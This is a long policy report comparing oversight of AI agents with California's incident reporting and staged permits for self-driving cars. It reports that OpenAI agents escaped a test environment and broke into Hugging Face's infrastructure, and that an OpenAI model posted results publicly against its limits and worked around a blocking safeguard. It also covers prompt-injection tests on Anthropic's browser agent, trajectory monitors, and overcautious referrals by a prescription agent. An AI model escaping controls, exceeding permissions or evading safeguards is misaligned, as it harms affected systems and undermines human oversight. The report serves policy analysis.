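| Hours of work | 500 | 800 |
| Unauthorised changes | 60 | 80 |
| Changes per 1,000 tasks | **60** | 80 |
| Changes per 1,000 turns | **5** | 20 |
| Changes per 10,000 tool calls | 10 | **5** |
| Changes per 100 hours | 12 | **10** |

Agent A is safer per task and per turn, while Agent B is safer per tool call and per hour. The shop should prefer Agent A, because it needs 1,000 jobs done and Agent A would make 20 fewer unauthorised changes over those jobs. Agent B's rate per tool call is low because many of its calls are harmless reads, much as easy suburban miles lowered the rates for cars. Agent B could halve its rate by making twice as many harmless calls.

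Rates per hour have the opposite problem, because a faster agent looks worse even if it makes the same mistakes on the same jobs. Rates per turn are also unreliable because turns vary so much in length. In Anthropic's study, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, yet a rate per turn counts them all equally.

Tasks are the most useful unit, but only for comparing similar jobs, because correcting a typing error and rebuilding a checkout page each count as one task. For a specific danger, it is better to count incidents per opportunity, such as wrong refunds per 1,000 refunds issued. Counting by task also avoids the false reassurance of the 0.8% figure for irreversible calls. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected averaged about 110 tool calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly at 0.8%, a session of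 that length would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in jobs such as emailing customers, which would make the share of sessions affected lower, but a rate per call doesn't show that share in either case.

Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests of an outside customer's agent into one session. It can count tool calls and knows which model made them, while the customer knows what the job was and what went wrong. Neither can calculate the rate of incidents per task for each model version without the other's records.

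### What the law requires

The laws now in place leave rates aside and require developers to report individual incidents, mostly very serious ones.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
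- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

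A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to state the exact model version or the amount of use from which an incident rate could be calculated.

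New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the report has the same four items, but the developer must file it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

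Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive fields. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

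The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote this definition for finished systems and then reused it for models. "Property" there seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most of what a software agent can damage. California's law expressly includes intangible property but sets a high threshold of a billion dollars.

| Event | California and New York | EU rules for general-purpose models |
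|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a shop's only record of its orders | Not reportable | Probably not, if data are not property |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt | Often not reportable | Probably reportable if the breach is serious |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Usually not reportable | Probably reportable if the breach is serious |
| A user stops an agent that is about to wipe a live database | Not reportable | No clear duty |

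The EU answers on break-ins and stolen weights are based on the European Commission's guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but do not bind the courts.

### Incidents that fell between the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. But LawAI reports that OpenAI did not notify the office of an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty to notify covers may be part of the reason.

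Executive Order N-9-26 directs California agencies to recommend changes to the state's definition so that it covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI wants developers to report observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. The current test for deception instead lets the company judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, which gives it as much discretion as carmakers in California had to decide when "safe operation" required a takeover.

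LawAI would also require developers to report near misses that they consider important to public safety. This would still leave out most failures that users catch, because the developer, who has the duty to report, may never hear of them. Members of the public can send reports to both states, but only about incidents that meet the same high thresholds. Early warnings like the failures that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model can easily go unreported under such laws.

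Congress may replace the state rules before they produce much data. The proposed FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to the US Commerce Department and override state laws on incident reporting and outside audits, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

### A specimen report

A more useful report would start with what the agent did or nearly did, whether or not a person took over. The following invented example is about the online shop.

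| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event definition | A tool call changes data, money, messages or access beyond what the user authorised, or would have done so if nobody had stopped it |
| What happened | The agent had permission to refund double delivery charges. It refunded the full price of the order to 212 customers. |
| Outcome | Completed (the alternative is "stopped in time") |
| Severity, 0 to 10 | Actual: 7. Worst plausible result: 8, if the agent had continued overnight. |
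| Exposure | In the same month: 340 tasks of this kind, 41,000 tool calls, 9,600 refunds |
| Other events that month | 2 completed, 9 stopped in time |
| Model and set-up | Model version, date of the standing instructions, list of tools, refund limit of $200, employee approval for each batch |
| Who noticed | The shop's accountant, after 26 hours. An employee had approved the batch and the automatic monitor had not blocked it. |
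| Effect undone? | Partly. 169 customers returned the money and 43 did not. Nobody could recall the confirmation emails. |

The entry on who noticed each error would be especially useful over many reports. If accountants and customers start finding a larger share of the errors, the approvals and monitors are getting worse at catching them, even if the total stays the same. Recording the set-up matters because changing the standing instructions or the refund limit can alter the agent's behaviour as much as changing the model can.

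A company that logs every near miss will look worse than one that logs none, so publishing a ranking that counts them would recreate the incentive that spoiled disengagement reports. Near misses are better suited to finding causes, while comparisons between agents should rely on completed events above a fixed severity. LawAI suggests borrowing from aviation, which gives people who report incidents some protection from penalties.

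Most users could not fill in this form today. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Who would check the reports

Companies have a reason to leave things out of incident reports, as Cruise did when it gave regulators an incomplete account of a serious crash in 2023. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without outside verification the California law may be enforced only in flagrant cases. LawAI adds that the law doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

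Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires leading AI developers to have an independent auditor check each year that they follow their own safety frameworks. New York dropped a similar requirement after heavy lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Michigan legislators have introduced a bill with an audit requirement, according to ARI. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will examine incident counts only if the framework mentions them.

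An auditor checking incident reports would need the complete logs, including those of tasks in which the company reported nothing. With only the logs of reported incidents, the auditor could confirm that the descriptions are accurate but couldn't find unreported incidents. The auditor should sample tasks at random, apply the event definition independently, and recount the tasks and tool calls used to measure exposure. For agents that run on a customer's systems, the auditor would also need the customer's permission and records.

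Two reviewers who search the same sample separately can estimate how many events both have missed. If the first finds a events, the second finds b, and they have c in common, the estimated total is

a × b / c

This formula can be tested on Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, where the true total is known. The human testers caught 143 commands, the classifier caught 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives an estimate of 978, but the true total was 1,053. The estimate is too low because the two checks tended to catch the same commands, presumably the more obvious ones. Auditors should expect the same bias in real logs and treat the result as a minimum.

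## Operating limits and staged permits for self-driving cars

Incident reports reach a regulator after something has gone wrong, but a permit can limit the damage beforehand by confining a new system to places and conditions it can probably handle. The regulator can then widen those limits as the evidence improves. California has regulated self-driving cars this way for more than a decade and tightened its rules in April 2026.

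### Inside the map but in fog

The formal name for a car's operating limits is its operational design domain. The California DMV's definition covers weather, time of day, traffic and type of road, whereas a geofence limits only location.

Suppose a robotaxi is approved to drive on every street in a coastal district, but not in dense fog. If dense fog comes in while the car is driving there, the car is still inside the geofence but outside its operating limits.

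Fog matters because a car should be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ R

Here v is the car's speed, t the delay before it brakes, a its braking rate and R the distance at which it reliably detects an obstacle. With a delay of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 60 metres to stop. If fog cuts its detection range to 50 metres, it could hit a stopped lorry. At 15 metres per second it needs only about 36 metres. The same street can therefore be safe at one speed and unsafe at another, so a map of permitted streets cannot capture this limit on its own.

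Limits on location are also easier to enforce. A car can check its position against a map, but it has to detect fog with sensors that fog degrades. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it has designed its cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside their operating limits. The company must also explain how a car recognises bad weather and what it does next. The car will often make a controlled stop, but stopping in a foggy traffic lane is also hazardous, so the company may plan for it to pull clear of traffic first.

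Sometimes people decide to suspend the whole fleet. Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before heavy rain and unusually high tides in November 2026 (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Its cars had backed up traffic during flooding the week before (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The approved area stayed the same, but the pause meant that no car had to recognise a flooded street by itself.

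### Three stages of permission

California's rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and its rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The 2026 rules set these conditions for a light vehicle that is meant to drive without anyone at the wheel:

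| Stage | Who is at the wheel | Main conditions for entry | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case and $5 million in financial cover | Members of the public may ride free |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 test miles with a driver and an updated safety case | Members of the public may ride free |
| Deployment | Nobody | 50,000 driverless test miles and an updated safety case | May pay, if the California Public Utilities Commission also approves |

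Companies testing vehicles above 10,000 pounds must drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage. Up to 400,000 of those miles may be in other states if the company supplies the reports California would have required. Companies have to spread their test miles throughout the operating limits they are applying for, so they cannot meet the requirement entirely on the easiest roads. But the rules do not set a number of miles for each condition, so a company could do most of its driving in good weather.

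A large company can clearly drive 50,000 miles quickly, though how much those miles can prove is a statistical question. Waymo averaged about 61,000 miles a day in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. A smaller developer with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 25 days to reach 50,000.

The regulator therefore relies heavily on the safety case, which must cover the risks of machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations, as well as malfunctions and dangers from a system that works as designed. Companies submit a description of their evidence rather than all of it because, as the California DMV explains in its reasons for the rules, the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The department can consult outside experts and ask for more information. It must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that the rules don't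 define, as the law firm Covington points out. The lack of a definition gives the regulator room to judge an unfamiliar technology, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether two companies have met the same standard.

A company with a deployment permit needs further approval for seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in maximum speed
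- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For a light vehicle, each application requires at least 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. A company has to apply to extend its operating hours, for example. New driving software is not on the list of changes that require an application, so a company may not have to apply when it replaces the neural network that steers its cars, provided the cars keep to the same operating limits. One argument for this arrangement is that approving every version in advance would delay safety fixes. But the test miles used to get a permit may have been driven with software that the cars no longer run.

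### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo began its driverless service in part of the Phoenix area and later took the same gradual approach elsewhere. It received approval for commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023. In the months before, city officials had documented dozens of cases in which self-driving cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

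Waymo's next large expansion needed two approvals, which came from the DMV in 2025 and the Public Utilities Commission on 14 August 2026. Together they cover the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that Waymo planned to expand gradually, starting with San Diego.

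Waymo may therefore operate in a much larger area than it serves. The state approves the outer boundary, and within it the company largely decides how quickly to send cars into new neighbourhoods. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities.

### Powers to narrow a permit

Regulators can also tighten operating limits. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced powers to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions. The department can also shorten operating hours or require a person in the car. In August 2023, it asked Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed. The department can now impose such a limit under an explicit rule.

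The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before it restricts a deployment permit. It can act at once if there is an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can be finished. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must show that it has dealt with the problem.

The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. Earlier that year, Waymo had taken its cars off Bay Area freeways after some drove into construction zones. In July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo was preparing to return after a six-week recall to update the software. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101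 on 5 November. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident. The order covers both driverless testing and deployment, so Waymo cannot continue the same driving as a test (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

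In this case the regulator intervened before a serious injury. It banned the cars from freeways, although their main problem was with construction zones. The ban is much broader than the problem, but Waymo can enforce it with a map. An order to avoid construction zones would have depended on the cars recognising them, which they had failed to do.

Local emergency officials have a faster and more temporary power to close an area, for example around a fire, by sending a company a message. The company then has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave the area or stay out of it. There is no deadline for the cars to be gone, and a car boxed in by fire engines may be unable to leave.

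### Tempe: the test driver as the only safeguard

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was on an established test route in dry weather, so neither a geofence nor a weather limit would have stopped it. The test driver was supposed to prevent such a crash but wasn't paying attention, and Uber had made that lapse more likely. According to the NTSB's investigation, the company had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one several months before the crash. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

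A second person helps only if the two do not lose concentration at the same time. If each misses one dangerous error in 50 and their lapses are independent, both will miss one in 2,500. But two people on the same uneventful loop are likely to become bored together, so the real benefit is smaller.

Arizona also had no approval process that could have exposed the weakness. Uber had moved its test cars there in December 2016, after California's DMV revoked their registrations because the company had refused to apply for a permit. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing causes. It recommended that the state require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and have independent experts review the application before testing begins.

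Uber stopped its road tests after the crash. When it resumed them in Pittsburgh that December, it had two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left the vehicle's factory-fitted automatic braking on. These changes addressed the failure by no longer relying solely on one person's concentration to prevent a crash.

California now requires a safety case before the first test with a driver, so the DMV can question a company's plan for supervising its drivers. But the state's specific requirements for test drivers do not include a device to detect inattention, so a company could meet all of them while relying on one bored driver. Companies must explain how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers, but not among test drivers in light cars, who face the same monotony.

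### Cruise: an incomplete account

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In a later recall notice, Cruise attributed this to its collision detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. The car was operating within its approved area and conditions. Pulling over is usually the right response to a fault, but here it made her injuries worse.

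The second failure was that Cruise did not point out the most important fact, the dragging, to regulators. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed its officials the next day ended at the first stop, and that it heard about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by the company later concluded that its staff had tried to show all of it in several meetings with officials, but that connection problems had probably interfered and the staff had not mentioned the dragging.

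On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, finding that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the suspension in effect returned it to the first stage. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 federal criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

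The staged permit worked as a sanction, but Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for three weeks first. Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV can demand video, the software version and a list of similar incidents, and can shorten the deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. Each car must keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the dragging happened after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, but the recorder rule does not guarantee that any exists.

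### The blackout: many cars asking for help at once

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage changed the driving conditions for Waymo's cars even though they were still inside their approved area.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, according to the company's statement in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. But sometimes a car sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. This is a sensible precaution on an ordinary day, but during the blackout the cars sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood waiting at intersections.

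A queue of this kind can grow suddenly. If the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and a blackout raises the number they receive from the normal 20 to 150, the backlog grows by 50 every minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes. Testing one car at an intersection without power would not reveal this, because that car would get its answer immediately.

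SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though this figure may count stops rather than separate cars, as a similar one from the State Assembly did. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The company eventually had its fleet pull over and park, then brought the cars back in groups, according to Smart Cities Dive.

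The cars' remote support was the check that failed. Waymo updated its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, trained its emergency hotline staff and began to sort operational problems by urgency. At a city hearing in March 2026, however, it declined to say how many remote workers it had for each car or when it would increase their capacity. Without that information, the city could not judge whether another surge would overwhelm the remote workers.

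Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, which addresses the long waits dispatchers had during the blackout. The legislature passed the law underlying this rule and the two-minute rule for closed areas in 2024, before the blackout, so the rules are not simply a response to it. They do not fix the shortage of remote help. A company must tell the California DMV how it decides how many remote assistants it needs, but the DMV sets no minimum number per car. An order to leave an area is also of little use to a car that is waiting for permission to cross an intersection.

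Philip Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and phone networks and block roads at the same time, so the cars might need help when they could not reach anyone. The safety case California requires must describe how a company tests its incident response plans, for example through simulations and practice drills. The DMV could use that provision to ask for a fleet-wide earthquake exercise, but the rules do not specifically require one.

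## Limited trials of AI agents

Developers and regulators have begun to test AI agents much as California admits self-driving cars, starting with a small trial within fixed limits and expanding it if the results are good. Whoever runs the trial has to set an agent's limits through permissions, because they can't be drawn on a map.

### What can serve as a boundary

The online shop that charged some customers twice for delivery could confine its agent in seven ways.

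| Limit | Example | How an effect can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent may issue refunds but not change the live site | Each refund sets off other software, such as the program that updates the accounts |
| Data | It sees only last month's orders | It copies a home address into an email |
| Recipients | It may write only to customers with an open complaint | A customer publishes the email |
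| Spending | It may refund up to $200 per order | Many small refunds add up |
| Duration | It works only while an employee is on duty | A job that it scheduled runs overnight |
| Users | Only five employees may give it tasks | They pass its work to people outside the trial |
| Reversible actions | It may make only changes that an employee can undo | Somebody relies on a change before anyone undoes it |

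Some of these limits are much firmer than others. If the payment provider rejects every refund above $200, the agent can't issue a larger one through that provider. A limit written only in the agent's instructions holds as long as the agent follows them.

A firm limit can also be the wrong one. A cap on each refund does not cap the total, which depends on how long the agent runs:

largest loss = limit per refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

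If the agent issued 50 refunds an hour at $200 each and the accountant took 26 hours to notice, the shop could lose $260,000. A second limit, on total refunds during the trial, would cap the loss at $2,000.

A geofence contains harm better than limits on an agent do, because a car does most of its damage where it is, while an agent mostly produces messages, files and payments that other people and programs pass on. Suppose the shop's agent answers one complaint with an email that wrongly promises $50 to everyone who ordered before June. It has used a permitted tool to write to a permitted recipient, and has spent nothing. But the customer posts the email on a forum, and by evening 400 people are asking for their money.

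Restricting an agent to reversible actions has a similar weakness, because many actions are reversible only until someone relies on them. Delaying the actions helps. If the shop holds outgoing emails for an hour, an employee can still delete a bad one, though replies will be slower.

### OpenAI's trial on its own staff

An effect of this kind reached outside OpenAI's trial of a model for long-running tasks. The model had already disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and the company restricted it to monitored use by some of its staff.

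One of the model's tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a method that considerably improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and acted outside its limits to do so.

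OpenAI quickly withdrew the posting, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. So a result from one developer's internal trial ended up in the work of a competitor's model. This did no harm and helped the other participants, but if the posting had contained a password or a customer's records, they would have seen those too before OpenAI withdrew it.

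Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a technical barrier. The new model often kept trying, which showed that barriers that had seemed adequate had worked partly because the earlier models stopped. A geofence that keeps a self-driving car within Phoenix doesn't have this problem, because better software doesn't make the car more likely to try to get around it.

In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and continued after a safeguard blocked it. It told the user that it was working around the safeguard. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each action can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

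The company paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user wants the task finished, and Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests, so the user's decision may be a weaker check than the monitor.

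Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gave no counts, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed action, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it could run. In another, the model tried for no good reason to connect to other employees' computers, and failed. These two ratings are easier to defend if severity is judged by what happened rather than by what could have happened.

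OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, several weeks after access was restored. The company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards during those weeks, and had begun adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but objected to the restart. He thinks the new safeguards mainly catch the model's attempts to get past its limits and do little to reduce its tendency to try. He doubts that the model simply forgot its instructions, and points out that OpenAI didn't explain why its earlier monitoring caught the behaviour only after it happened.

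The objection is strong because the replay measured how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and OpenAI published no figure for how often the model still attempted them. OpenAI does report that training on instructions kept the model within bounds for longer. Good monitoring may be enough to justify restarting a small trial among staff, but it is much weaker support for a wide release, where a model with the same tendency would act on many more systems, some of them without a monitor.

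### Anthropic's browser agent

A trial among a company's own staff shows little about how an agent handles people who want it to fail, and an agent that browses the web will encounter such people. In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a Chrome extension that let its model Claude click, type and fill in forms. The company blocked Claude from categories of websites including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Claude also had to ask before publishing, buying something or sharing personal data.

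Blocking categories of sites is the closest any of these trials comes to a geofence, but an attack can still arrive through an allowed site. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude deleted a user's messages, following instructions in an email that posed as a security notice. Across 123 similar staged attacks, Claude did what the attacker wanted 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

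Anthropic widened the pilot that November to everyone on its most expensive individual plan, and in December to all paying subscribers. By then it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. This later test used different attacks that adapted to the model's defences, so its rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, but the improvement was clearly large.

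Anthropic said that a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who gets a malicious page in front of 10,000 agents would succeed about 100 times. The published rates also come from staged attacks, so they measure how well the agent resists an attack, but not how often the pilot's users encountered one or how much harm it did.

### Utah's prescription agent

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set the limits for a trial by the health technology company Doctronic, which began using an AI agent in the state in January 2026 to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The office can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product that has no clear legal route to market. The terms of the trial are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties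 signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

The agent may renew only 191 drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list excludes injected drugs and controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. The agent can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new one or change a dose.

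A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent matches the name and the drug, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. It asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
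4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician.
5. In the first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that it came from an AI system and can send it back for review.

Human checking decreases over three phases, but published accounts disagree about how quickly. Under the signed agreement, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the fact, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes advance review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare also reports a 10% sample for the second phase, with random sampling in the third.

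The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so requiring 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 checks in advance, and every class would be tested before the second phase. As the signed agreement is worded, most of the first 250 patients might be taking blood pressure pills, and the agent would enter the second phase with hardly any record on antidepressants or blood thinners. The state can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the discrepancy.

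### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report percentages, which are converted below to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Decision | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
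| – first physician wanted more information | 65 |
| Agent passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| – physician thought this was appropriate | 193 |
| – physician thought it was overly cautious | 87 |

The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended. A second physician reviewed the other 65 cases and agreed with the agent in about 43 of them. The state could then report that 97% of the renewals had the support of at least one physician.

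The 97% figure is biased upward, because a second opinion could only raise it. Nobody reports that a second physician checked a sample of the 655 renewals the first had approved, and such a check might have found some that should have been refused. The same gap weakens the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that physicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other, because disputed cases alone are a poor measure of how often physicians agree.

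Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, so the review was not independent. They also judged each renewal on the information that the agent had gathered. If the agent had failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might have approved the renewal without knowing about it. Agreement between agent and physician is evidence that the agent applies the guidelines much as a physician would, but it is weaker evidence that the patient was well enough to go without a visit.

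Physicians found 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, but the state's AI office called the caution welcome in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. The office has the better argument for now, because a needless referral takes a physician a few minutes and tuning would create a different agent from the one that produced the first five months' results.

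About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with reviewing physicians as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, but the state thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was no solid evidence of benefit yet, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later phases.

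### The dispute with the medical board

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension. They had learned of the trial only after it launched. Their medical objection was that a physician renewing a prescription has to consider whether the dose still suits the patient, whether side effects have appeared and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

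The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the trial already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision. It added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, the department warned the board that the law requires board members to agree on such letters in public meetings.

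The reply reasonably defends the first phase, in which the agent cannot send a prescription to a pharmacy on its own. But the trial is meant to find out whether physicians can stop approving every renewal, and their approval now is no reason to expect the agent to be safe without it. Review by other specialists also does not address the complaint that the body that licenses physicians found out afterwards.

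Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians in June, supported the board and urged it to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the decision remains with the state.

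*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, had criticised the trial in March for launching with thin evidence and no plan for independent evaluation. It also pointed out that renewal appointments give physicians a chance to find other health problems. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote about the trial for the same journal, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received.

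Utah has since acted on several of these complaints. It published data, began an independent review and set up a joint working group with the medical board. The state now lists Mello among its advisers on AI in healthcare.

### Redrawing the limits during the trial

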